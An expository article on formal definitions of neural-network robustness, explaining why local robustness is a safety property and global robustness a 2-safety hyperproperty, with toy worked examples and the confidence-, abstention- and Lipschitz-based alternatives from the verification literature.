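# Local and Global Robustness of Neural Networks as Safety and 2-Safety Properties

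## What does it mean to call a neural network robust?

In machine learning, a model is robust if its answers stay the same when its inputs change slightly. Most robustness research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "ostrich" for a photograph. A claim of robustness may concern a single input or every input the network could receive, and proving it for one input shows little about the others.

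### What a classifier computes

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers (a vector), such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry of the result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. If f(x) is the vector of logits for input x, the predicted class is F(x) = argmax f(x), the class with the largest logit.

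Many classifiers then apply the softmax function, which replaces each logit z with e^z divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The results are positive, add up to 1 and keep the order of the logits, so the predicted class does not change. The largest result is the network's confidence, as Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) use the word in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used "confidence" for the raw score of each class, so in older papers it is not always a number between 0 and 1. If the two highest scores tie, the input lies on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

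Suppose a classifier takes a single real number x as input and outputs two logits, x for class A and 0 for class B. If ties go to A, the network predicts A when x is at least 0 and B otherwise, so its decision boundary is the point x = 0. Softmax gives class A the value e^x/(e^x + 1), which equals 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The confidence, which is the softmax value of the predicted class, is 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)). It is 0.5 at the boundary, about 0.73 at x = 1 and about 0.88 at x = 2.

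### Adversarial examples

Interest in robustness goes back largely to a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. The exact problem is hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine to approximate the solution. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They named such inputs adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image "ostrich".

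Random noise does far less damage than crafted changes. On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% using crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. A network can therefore pass many random tests and still have an adversarial example very close to each test image. Confidence is not much of a warning sign either, since Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks give the wrong answer with high confidence.

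Many defences followed. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe how someone typically proposes a defence and shows that it stops the known attacks, and then a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weakens it. Because a failed attack proves only that this attack failed, researchers turned to formal definitions of robustness that they can hope to prove a network meets. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wanted such a proof for prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, because a slight disturbance in the sensor data could change the advice to turn or to hold course.

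### Measuring a small change

A formal definition needs a measure of "slightly", and two are in common use. The ℓ2 norm gives the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change in any one coordinate. The ε-ball around a point x₀ is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x₀, and ε is called the perturbation radius. The ball is round in the ℓ2 norm and a hypercube in the ℓ∞ norm. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the hypercube is convenient for verification because its sides are linear constraints.

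A radius means nothing until one knows the norm. The digit images above have 784 pixels. If every pixel changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 but the ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If a single pixel changes by 0.5, both distances are 0.5. So two published radii are comparable only if both the norm and the scaling of the inputs agree. (With one input coordinate, as in the small example, the norms coincide and the distance is |x − x′|.)

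Neither norm matches human judgments of which pictures are similar. Two photographs of the same object from different angles can be very far apart in pixel space, and a guarantee for a small ball around one then does not cover the other.

### The local and the global definition

Local robustness at an input x₀, for a radius ε, is the condition

for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(x₀).

Local robustness at x₀ means that every input x within distance ε of x₀ gets the same class as x₀. The point x₀ and the radius ε are fixed, and only x varies.

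With ε = 1.5, the one-dimensional classifier is locally robust at x₀ = 2 but not at x₀ = 1. The ball around 2 runs from 0.5 to 3.5, and the network outputs A throughout because every number in it is at least 0. The ball around 1 runs from −0.5 to 2.5, and the network outputs A at 1 but B at −0.5. It would be locally robust at 1 with a radius of 1 or less. Local robustness therefore depends on the network, the point and the radius, so saying that a network "is locally robust" is incomplete without giving the point and radius.

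Real networks are also more robust at some inputs than at others. Katz and colleagues used their verification program, Reluplex, to test one of the ACAS Xu networks at five arbitrary inputs, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. At one input they found an adversarial example within a radius of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. At three others they proved robustness up to 0.1, the largest radius they tried.

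In their companion paper, Katz and colleagues name two drawbacks of the local definition. A proof at one point does not cover the infinitely many points that nobody has checked. Someone also has to choose an acceptable radius for each point, since an input deep inside a class ought to tolerate more change than one near the border between two classes. The first drawback seems more serious. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) still describe local checks as partial assurance that can miss unsafe behaviour in unexplored regions of the input space.

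The plain definition of global robustness frees the second input as well:

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(x′).

Global robustness requires that any two inputs within distance ε of each other get the same class, which amounts to local robustness at every point of the input space. The global formula differs from the local one only in a quantifier, but a counterexample to it is a pair of inputs, whereas a single input near a known x₀ is enough to violate local robustness. That is why computer scientists class local robustness as a safety property and global robustness as a 2-safety property. Taken literally, the global formula is also too strict. As Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) observe in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, any non-degenerate classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Usable versions therefore require compatible answers, and they differ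 in how they define compatibility.

### Robust and correct

Neither formula includes the input's true class. A network that answers A to every input satisfies both at every radius, even though it is useless. In the small example, if the input 2 really belongs to class B, the network is wrong at 2, and its local robustness for ε = 1.5 means that it gives the same wrong answer everywhere from 0.5 to 3.5. Conversely, if 1 really belongs to class A, the network is right at 1, but changing the input by 1.5 can change its answer.

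Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate, meaning a proof that a prediction cannot change within some radius, establishes that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certifying correctness would require access to the true class at the moment of use, which is what the classifier is there to predict.

Papers do not always distinguish robustness from accuracy, so it helps to check which definition a result uses. Athavale and colleagues introduce robustness in their 2024 paper as the ability to make accurate predictions under perturbation, but their formula requires only that the predicted class stay the same. Liu and colleagues require the network to predict a desired label throughout the ball around an input. If that label is the true one, a proof shows that the network's prediction is both correct and stable, though only for that input.

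### How a proof is possible

An ε-ball around a real input contains too many points to test one by one, so a proof has to cover them all together. One way is to bound how fast the network's output can change. A function g has the Lipschitz bound K if |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′, meaning that its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. For a classifier, the useful g is the margin, which is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival class. If the margin at x₀ is m, the predicted class's logit stays above the rival's for any input change smaller than m/K. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes this check, with a separate bound for each rival class.

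In the small example, the margin of A over B is x itself, so K = 1, and at x = 2 the method gives a radius of 2, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Other ways of bounding the same network are looser. Brau and colleagues' general theorem bounds the whole vector of logits, which in the ℓ2 norm divides the radius by √2, reducing it to about 1.41. This radius is also valid, but it is too small to establish robustness at ε = 1.5, which we know holds. For deep networks, the bound that takes the least computation is the product of the individual layers' bounds. It is typically much too large, so the resulting radii are much too small.

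A verifier is a program that takes a claim about a network, here local robustness at x₀ for a radius ε, and returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it returns true or false for every claim, given enough time. The √2 calculation is sound but not complete. So are many of the faster verifiers, which enclose all the outputs the network could produce on the ball in a larger, simpler shape. If the whole shape lies within one class, the claim is proved. If part of the shape lies outside that class, the network's actual outputs may still all lie within it, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

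A verifier can easily be complete without being sound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define a complete verifier as one that confirms every true claim. They note that an ordinary attack meets this definition if it reports "true" whenever it finds no adversarial example, though it will also confirm some false claims. They also warn that existing soundness proofs apply to the network as a function on real numbers, whereas a deployed network runs in rounded computer arithmetic.

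Having both takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The naive approach tries every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, up to 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Reluplex avoids most of this splitting, but for one of the five inputs it still took about four hours to prove robustness at radius 0.1, compared with six seconds at radius 0.01.

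Verifiers have improved a good deal since, and an annual competition compares them. A typical task consists of one network, one image, one radius and a time limit. A correct result earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150, which discourages guessing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem.

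Even a perfect score on such tasks would not show that the tasks match what a user needs. Someone choosing between two classifiers may want to know the share of test inputs on which each network is both correct and provably stable. A radiologist reading one scan wants assurance about the network's answer for that scan rather than a percentage. An aviation authority that has to approve a collision-avoidance network before it flies would want a guarantee for the whole input domain, including situations that no test set contains.

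## Why is local robustness a safety property and global robustness a 2-safety property?

Computer scientists classify requirements by the evidence needed to refute them. One bad run of a system is enough to refute some requirements, while refuting others requires comparing two runs that may each look acceptable on their own. The theory behind this distinction comes from computer security.

### Requirements on single runs

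Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent a system by the set T of its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states that the system passes through in one run. For a classifier, the input and the predicted class are enough, so when the one-dimensional example classifier runs on the input 2, its trace is (2, A). Athavale and colleagues (2024) also record the values entering and leaving every layer, but they note that the input of a deterministic network determines its whole trace, so a claim about all traces amounts to a claim about all inputs.

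A trace property is a set P of allowed traces. A system with trace set T satisfies P if every trace in T belongs to P (T ⊆ P). Whether P allows a trace does not depend on the system's other traces, so we can check the traces one at a time.

A safety property is a trace property P such that every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send data over a network after reading a file. Once a program has done so, the violation can be established from its trace up to that point. "Every request eventually gets a response" is a trace property but not a safety property, because a response could always come later. The classifiers discussed here stop after their last layer, so any violation of a trace property appears within one finite run, and the difference between trace properties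 and safety properties hardly matters for them.

A safety property can cover a very large set of inputs. Athavale and colleagues give the example that a network's confidence must be at least some threshold on every input. A single input with lower confidence is enough to violate this property. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that none of the 42 ACAS Xu networks they tested reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also checked whether one network always gives one of two particular answers when the vertical separation is large, and Reluplex found an input that broke this rule. So covering the whole input space does not by itself make global robustness a 2-safety property.

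### Requirements on several runs together

Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set H of sets of traces. A system whose set of traces is T satisfies H if T ∈ H, so H constrains all the system's traces taken together. Any trace property P can be expressed as a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, but many hyperproperties do not correspond to any trace property.

Their model case is noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what a public observer sees. For a deterministic program that takes a public number p and a secret bit s, this means that any two runs with the same p produce the same public output, whatever s is in each. Suppose the program outputs p + s. With p = 3 and s = 1 it outputs 4, as would a harmless program that always outputs p + 1. With p = 3 and s = 0 it outputs 3, as would a harmless program that always outputs p. Neither run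 alone shows a leak, but the two together prove one, because the public input stayed the same and the output changed with the secret.

Terauchi and Aiken (2005), in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem*, called such a requirement a 2-safety property. Their informal definition, quoted by Clarkson and Schneider, is a "property that can be refuted by observing two finite traces". The definition covered only deterministic programs and ignored runs that never end, but neither restriction matters for the classifiers discussed here.

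Clarkson and Schneider then generalised the idea from two traces to k. A hyperproperty H is k-safety if, for every system that violates it, there is a set M of at most k finite traces such that each trace in M begins some trace of the system, and any system whose traces include continuations of everything in M also violates H. With k = 1 this is ordinary safety. Their example for larger k is a system that splits a secret into k shares, all needed to reconstruct it, and must never output all k shares across its runs. If each run outputs one share, it takes k runs to prove a violation.

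Some hyperproperties cannot be refuted by any finite number of runs. One example is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second, since enough fast runs could always offset the slow ones seen so far.

Plain global robustness has the same form as noninterference. Noninterference requires any two runs with the same public input to produce the same public output, while plain global robustness requires any two runs whose inputs lie within ε of each other to produce the same class.

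### Why one run refutes local robustness

To check local robustness at x₀, run the network there once and write down the class c = F(x₀). From then on c is a constant, and the requirement becomes

for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = c.

The allowed traces are those whose input lies outside the ε-ball, plus those inside it whose class is c. A single run inside the ball with any other class therefore violates the property. In the earlier example at x₀ = 1 with ε = 1.5, the violating trace is (−0.5, B). *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that the fixed input supplies a known class to compare with, so one execution at x shows whether x is a counterexample.

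The check also needs only one copy of the network if the requirement concerns scores instead of classes, because the scores at x₀ are constants, just as c was. In their companion paper to *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues tested a version in which the score of every class must stay within a tolerance of its value at x₀. They checked one ACAS Xu network at five points with a radius of 0.018. All five passed with a tolerance of 0.03, and two failed with a tolerance of 0.01.

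However, the set of allowed traces now depends on the network under test. Two networks that classify x₀ differently allow different classes inside the ball, so no single set P works for both. Strictly speaking, "the same class as at x₀" compares two runs, and it becomes a safety property only once the run at x₀ has fixed that class as a constant. Most papers leave this step implicit. For example, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls local robustness a safety property, although its formula refers to the network's own output at the reference input. This makes little difference in practice, because running a network once takes very little computation compared with verifying it.

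If c is the label from the data set, the set P is the same for every network, and local robustness is a safety property without qualification. In their 2018 survey *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues describe an adversary whose target is any label except the correct one. Using the data set label also makes the requirement stronger, because a network that misclassifies x₀ itself violates it.

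### Why no trace property captures global robustness

Global robustness cannot be turned into a trace property in the same way, and we can prove this with three classifiers that each take one real number as input. The first always outputs A, the second always outputs B, and the third is the example classifier, whose output changes at 0.

Suppose, for contradiction, that some set P of traces captures plain global robustness for a given ε > 0, meaning that a network satisfies P exactly when it is globally robust.

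1. The constant-A classifier is globally robust, since no two inputs get different classes. P therefore contains the trace (x, A) for every x.
2. The constant-B classifier is globally robust for the same reason, so P also contains (x, B) for every x.
3. Every trace of the example classifier has the form (x, A) or (x, B), so all its traces belong to P. It therefore satisfies P.
4. But the example classifier is not globally robust. The inputs ε/4 and −ε/4 are only ε/2 apart, and they get the classes A and B.

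This contradicts the assumption, so no such P exists. The example classifier satisfies every trace property that both constant classifiers satisfy.

Recording more detail in each trace does not help. If the traces include the logits, the example classifier's run at 2 has the logits 2 for A and 0 for B. A network that outputs these logits for every input is globally robust and has the same trace at 2. Each of the classifier's other runs can be matched by a constant network in the same way, so P would again have to allow all of the classifier's runs.

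Two traces, however, are always enough to show a violation. If a network is not globally robust, it assigns different classes to some pair of inputs within ε of each other, and adding more runs to the runs on those two inputs cannot remove the violation. Plain global robustness is therefore a 2-safety property, and the proof above shows that it is not a 1-safety property.

### From one fixed point to every point

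Global robustness amounts to local robustness at every point, so it can seem puzzling that local robustness at each point is a safety property but global robustness is not. After all, an intersection of trace properties is always a trace property, because a trace belongs to the intersection exactly when it belongs to each of them.

Local robustness is a safety property because x₀ is a single known input, so one run of the network gives the constant c = F(x₀) needed for the check. In global robustness, x₀ ranges over infinitely many inputs. Nobody can compute F(x₀) for all of them beforehand, so it stays in the formula as the unknown result of another run, which makes this a 2-safety property. Katz and colleagues explain that the global query is harder to encode because neither of its two inputs is fixed.

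Global robustness would also be a trace property if the reference classes came from outside the network. Seshia and colleagues give two formulations of global robustness. The first requires that, for every input x and every small enough change δ, the network's answer at x + δ avoids a set of forbidden answers, which may depend on x. If the forbidden answers are all the labels except the correct one, the formula involves only one output of the network, so it is a trace property even though x varies. The second formulation requires similar answers on every pair of close inputs. It involves two outputs, so it is a hyperproperty.

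The version with correct labels has little practical use as a global requirement, because nobody has a correct label for every possible input. It also cannot hold if two inputs with different correct labels lie within 2ε of each other, because the point halfway between them is within ε of both and would need both labels. Suppose the true boundary in the one-dimensional example is at 0 and ε is 1.5. Then 0.5 is within ε of both −0.5, whose correct label is B, and 1, whose correct label is A, so no label for 0.5 is acceptable.

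### Counterexamples, logs and divided domains

A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of inputs. A verifier that encloses the network's outputs in a larger shape may report a pair that does not violate the property. Fukuda and colleagues check a reported pair by running the network on both inputs and comparing the outputs.

A genuine pair does not show which of the two answers is wrong, or whether either is. If the true boundary in the example is at 0, the answers at −0.5 and 0.5 are both correct, yet they violate plain global robustness for ε = 1.5. If both inputs belong to the same class, at least one answer is wrong, but the two runs do not contain enough information to tell which.

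A monitor that examines the logged runs of a deployed classifier one at a time, using a fixed rule, cannot detect violations of global robustness without risking false alarms. Every constant classifier is globally robust, so a monitor that must never raise an alarm about a globally robust network has to accept every combination of an input and a class. It therefore never raises an alarm about any network.

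Comparing the logged runs can reveal a violation only if the log contains two inputs within ε of each other. A log of 1,000 runs has 499,500 pairs, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, there may be no pair that close. In their work on hyperproperties, Clarkson and Schneider assume an observer who can reset the system at any time and start a new run. For a network, this means taking a logged input and running the network on its neighbours.

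Dividing a large problem into parts, a common tactic, is also harder when the property concerns pairs of inputs. For a safety property, one can cut the input domain into pieces and verify each separately, because every input lies in some piece. Katz and colleagues suggest doing the same for global robustness, to spread the work over several machines. But two close inputs can lie on opposite sides of a cut, and then no machine compares them. If the example classifier's domain is cut at 0, its answer is constant on each side, so both pieces pass at every radius even though the whole classifier fails.

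The problem is milder under Katz and colleagues' definition, which limits how far each class's score may differ between close inputs. If both pieces include the cut, the straight line between two close inputs on opposite sides crosses it at a point that belongs to both pieces, so the two inputs' scores for each class can differ by at most twice the tolerance. Extending every piece by ε on all sides, within the domain, removes the problem, because any two close inputs then share at least one piece.

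Clarkson and Schneider prove that removing traces from a system never violates a safety hyperproperty, so a network that is globally robust on a domain is also globally robust on every subset of it.

### How the classification reached neural networks

In 2017, *Reluplex* already formulated "global adversarial robustness" as a property of two runs. Katz and colleagues check it by placing two copies of the network side by side, each with its own input. This is a form of self-composition, the standard way to turn a question about two runs into a question about one.

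The 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues aims to classify properties of neural networks by their meaning and by the kind of trace set they require. Boetius and Leue credit it with observing that global robustness and monotonicity are hyperproperties. In the survey's example of monotonicity, a network that approves a loan for one applicant should also approve a loan for anyone who has a higher income but is otherwise identical. Because this rule compares two decisions, no single decision can violate it. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021), a talk at a workshop on hyperproperties, sorts specifications along four dimensions, one of which is whether they are trace properties or hyperproperties. Its example of a trace property for a network fixes one input and lets the other vary.

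By 2024, Athavale and colleagues were explicitly calling global robustness a 2-safety property. They classified global fairness the same way, since it requires that two people who are similar except for a sensitive attribute get the same decision. They repeat the classification of global robustness in their 2026 paper and use it to explain why verifying this property takes so much more computation, since a proof has to relate two traces that both range over all inputs.

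Global robustness is harder to verify than local robustness, only partly because it involves a second run. In 2017, Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Katz and colleagues gave two reasons. Verifying global robustness requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. It also involves a large input domain, which leaves many more ReLUs undecided. A small ball around x₀ often determines whether a ReLU is active or inactive, so the verifier doesn't have to try both cases. A large domain can also make a property of single runs hard to verify. Reluplex ran out of time on the requirement that one ACAS Xu network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, and Katz and colleagues attributed this partly to the size of the input domain.

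## Why does the plain global definition fail, and what replaces it?

Plain global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. On a connected domain (one not split into separate pieces), only a classifier that gives every input the same class can satisfy this, however small ε is.

### The impossibility proof

Suppose a classifier F gives class A to an input a and class B to an input b, and that the domain contains the straight line from a to b, as any box-shaped domain does.

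1. Choose a whole number n larger than ‖a − b‖/ε and divide the line into n equal steps. The result is a chain of inputs x₀ = a, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ = b, in which neighbours are less than ε apart.
2. If F were globally robust, F(x₀) would equal F(x₁), F(x₁) would equal F(x₂), and so on up to F(xₙ).
3. F(a) would then equal F(b), but a and b have different classes. So at least one pair of neighbours in the chain must disagree, and that pair violates the definition.

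In the one-dimensional example classifier with ε = 1.5, the points a = 2 and b = −2 are 4 apart, so three steps are enough to connect them. The chain is 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2, and its classes are A, A, B, B. The middle two points violate the definition because they are within ε of each other but have different classes.

A connected domain may not contain the straight line between two inputs, but a similar argument works. If some input could not be reached from a by a chain of steps shorter than ε, it would be at least ε away from every input that could. The domain would then split into two pieces with a gap between them. A connected domain has no such gap, so these chains reach every input.

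The proof does not depend on how F works or how accurate it is, so more data, better training or a larger network cannot help. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would fail the definition.

The argument against the plain global definition assumes that every input has exactly one class. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, points out that a two-class classifier can still satisfy the definition if its scores tie across a strip between the classes and either class counts as an acceptable answer there. In his one-dimensional example, both scores equal ½ from −0.5 to 0.5, so any two inputs within distance 1 of each other share a top-scoring class. Wurm considers such functions very artificial and does not expect ordinary training to produce them.

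The proof works because equality carries over from one pair to the next along the chain. A usable definition has to break the chain, either by not comparing some pairs or by accepting unequal answers.

### Discrete and disconnected domains

Digital images form a discrete domain. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels, scaled from 0 to 1, two different images are at least 1/255 (about 0.004) apart in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm. Every classifier satisfies the plain definition for any smaller ε, because no two different images are close enough to compare, but such radii are too small to matter. The proof applies again once ε reaches 1/255, because we can turn any image into any other by changing one pixel by one level at a time.

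A classifier can satisfy the plain definition if its domain has wide gaps. The example classifier would satisfy it for every ε below 2 if it only received inputs of at most −1 or at least 1. Real data may have gaps like this, since nobody would take a photograph that is a pixel-by-pixel blend of a panda and an ostrich. But a proof that uses the gaps needs an exact description of which inputs are possible. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, note that a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally does not exist, so their definition covers every input, including meaningless noise. An attacker may also be able to submit inputs from inside the gap.

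### Abstaining between the classes

Leino and colleagues give the classifier an extra output, ⊥, by which it declines to name a class. Their version of global robustness is

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = F(x′) or F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥.

A chain of inputs from a to b can now go from class A through ⊥ to class B without any pair violating the definition. The definition guarantees that inputs with different classes are always more than ε apart, and on a connected domain, a margin of inputs labeled ⊥ separates them.

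One way to satisfy the replacement definition is to return an ordinary classifier's answer where it is locally robust at radius ε/2, and ⊥ elsewhere. Two inputs with different classes cannot both pass this test if they lie within ε of each other, because their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both and would need both classes. For ε = 1.5, the example classifier would answer A from 0.75 upwards, B below −0.75, and ⊥ in between. Leino and colleagues build the test into the network using a Lipschitz bound.

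If such a system answers A, no input within ε gets the answer B, though some may get ⊥. However, the system gives no answer near the boundary, even where the original classifier was right. The definition also allows a small change to turn ⊥ into an answer. For example, the input −0.4 gets ⊥, but adding 1.5 makes it 1.1, which gets A. If the true class of −0.4 is B, an attacker can turn an abstention into a wrong answer without violating the definition.

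### Exempting answers with low confidence

At a decision boundary the two highest softmax values are equal, so neither can exceed 0.5. Athavale and colleagues used this fact in 2024 to exempt inputs near the boundary. For a confidence threshold τ, their definition is

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then F(x) = F(x′).

This is the asymmetric form, because only x needs high confidence. It amounts to local robustness at every input whose confidence exceeds τ. The paper's definition is slightly more general. It sets a separate tolerance for each input feature, so it can handle categorical features such as occupation, where two values are either the same or different.

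The same group argued in 2026 that the asymmetric form is often stricter than necessary. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. The asymmetric form counts this as a violation for any threshold below 95%. But if the system sends every answer below 80% to a person, nobody would act on the 60% answer. Athavale and colleagues therefore proposed a symmetric form, which compares two inputs only if both have high confidence:

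for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then F(x) = F(x′).

A network satisfies the symmetric form exactly when replacing every answer of confidence τ or less with ⊥ produces a system that satisfies Leino and colleagues' abstention definition.

A network that satisfies the asymmetric form also satisfies the symmetric form at the same threshold or any higher one. On a box-shaped domain, this still holds when the symmetric form uses twice the radius, by the same midpoint argument as for abstention.

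### The two confidence forms on the example

The example classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)). It exceeds 0.75 when e^(−|x|) < 1/3, or |x| > ln 3 ≈ 1.10. So with high confidence, the classifier outputs A when x is above 1.10 and B when x is below −1.10.

With ε = 1.5, the symmetric form holds because confident inputs of different classes are always more than 2.20 apart. The asymmetric form fails because the classifier assigns 1.1 to class A with confidence just above 0.75, but assigns −0.4, which is 1.5 away, to class B with confidence 0.60. Athavale and colleagues use this classifier and pair of inputs to prove that the symmetric form does not imply the asymmetric one.

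A high enough threshold makes either form hold, but the asymmetric form requires a higher one. At ε = 1.5, the asymmetric form holds if every confident input is more than 1.5 from the boundary, which takes a threshold of about 0.82. For the symmetric form, a distance of 0.75 on each side is enough, so a threshold of about 0.68 will do. With the threshold kept at 0.75, the asymmetric form holds up to a radius of 1.10 and the symmetric form up to 2.20.

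The choice between the two forms depends on what happens to low-confidence answers. If a system acts on every answer, the symmetric form is too weak, because a small change to the input can still turn a confident correct answer into a low-confidence wrong one. If a person reviews all low-confidence answers, the symmetric form ensures that the answers the system accepts for nearby inputs never conflict.

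Even with review, the symmetric form allows an attack that the asymmetric form prevents. Suppose the original input is −0.4, which belongs to class B. Its confidence is 0.60, so a person would review it. An attacker who adds 1.5 gets the system to accept the answer A without review. The symmetric form allows this because the original had low confidence. The asymmetric form requires a confident input to receive the same class as every input within ε, including the original.

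### A minimal bound for each class

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the margin in the logits instead of the softmax value. The margin of class c at x is the logit of c minus the largest logit of any other class. Given a class c and a set of allowed perturbations, they call a network δ-globally robust for c if

for all x and every allowed perturbation x′ of x: if the margin of c at x is at least δ, then F(x′) = c.

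This has the same structure as the asymmetric form, but it considers one class at a time. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest δ that works, called the minimal globally robust bound, instead of fixing the threshold beforehand. For class A in the example, with ε = 1.5, the bound is 1.5. An input of at least 1.5 stays at or above 0 after any allowed change, while an input of 1.4 can move to −0.1.

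A separate bound for each class can show that a network is much more robust on some classes than others. The perturbations can also be rotations, shifts or changes in brightness instead of points in a ball. These may alter many pixels by a large amount without changing what the picture shows. A targeted version of the property rules out only changes to one particular class. For example, a designer might tolerate a network that classifies a perturbed image of a dog as a cat, but not one that classifies it as a truck.

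Bounds from different networks are hard to compare because logits have no fixed scale. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 multiplies every bound by 10 but changes no prediction. A margin also doesn't correspond to a fixed softmax confidence when there are more than two classes. A margin of 1.5 gives a confidence of 0.82 with two classes, but only 0.33 with ten classes if the other nine logits are all 1.5 below the largest.

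### Bounding how far the outputs can move

Another way out is to leave classes aside and require the network's outputs to change only a little:

for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ δ for every class i.

Katz and colleagues used essentially this (ε, δ) form in 2017. A chain of inputs poses no problem for it, because small changes in the scores at each step can add up to a large change between the ends of the chain.

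If every logit has the Lipschitz bound K, the (ε, δ) form holds for every ε with δ = Kε. The converse is false for a single choice of ε and δ, since a logit could still jump by δ between two almost identical inputs. But if |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ holds for all pairs within ε of each other, then on a box-shaped domain it holds for all pairs, because we can divide the line between two inputs into short steps and add up the changes. Wurm therefore notes that the global version of Lipschitz robustness is ordinary Lipschitz continuity, whatever ε is.

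A classifier can satisfy the (ε, δ) form and still change class, because the form only bounds how far the scores move. The example satisfies it with ε = δ = 1.5, but its class changes between 0.1 and −0.1, where the scores move by only 0.2. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen make this objection to earlier work on the stability of outputs. The class cannot change if the margin exceeds 2δ, because the winning logit can fall by at most δ and any other logit can rise by at most δ. When the output is a quantity, such as a steering angle, the (ε, δ) form is already the natural requirement.

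A Lipschitz bound can also establish the asymmetric confidence form. If the confidence at x is above τ, the largest logit exceeds every other logit by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). So if K bounds how fast the difference between any two logits can change, the asymmetric form holds for every ε up to ln(τ/(1 − τ))/K. In the example, K is 1 and τ is 0.75, so the bound gives ln 3, which is the largest radius at which the asymmetric form holds.

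In theory, the global (ε, δ) form is no harder to decide than local robustness. Wurm proves that, for ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm, both problems are co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Comparing only within categories

Research on fairness arrived at global definitions by a different route. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, call a network globally individually fair if it gives the same class to any two similar people, where similar means that each feature i differs by at most its own tolerance εᵢ. To measure how fair a network is, they divide the input space into partitions, one for each combination of categorical values, and report the percentage of partitions that contain no counterexample. Within these partitions, the requirement is

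for all x and x′ with the same categorical values: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every numerical feature i, then F(x) = F(x′).

Biswas (2022), in *Fairify*, also divides the input space, and either certifies each part or finds a counterexample in it.

Partitioning removes the comparisons between categories, but each partition can still be a connected domain. If its numerical features are real numbers with tolerances above 0, the impossibility proof applies inside it, so the partition passes only if the network gives the same class throughout. Suppose a network approves a loan whenever the applicant's income is at least 30,000. With a tolerance of 1 on income, applicants earning 29,999.50 and 30,000.20 form a counterexample in every partition, even if the network ignores sex and ethnicity.

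Athavale and colleagues (2024) object that partitioning does not allow continuous features alone to change the class, so it is unsuitable for robustness, where the inputs are often entirely continuous. They add that it misses conflicting pairs of inputs that fall in different partitions.

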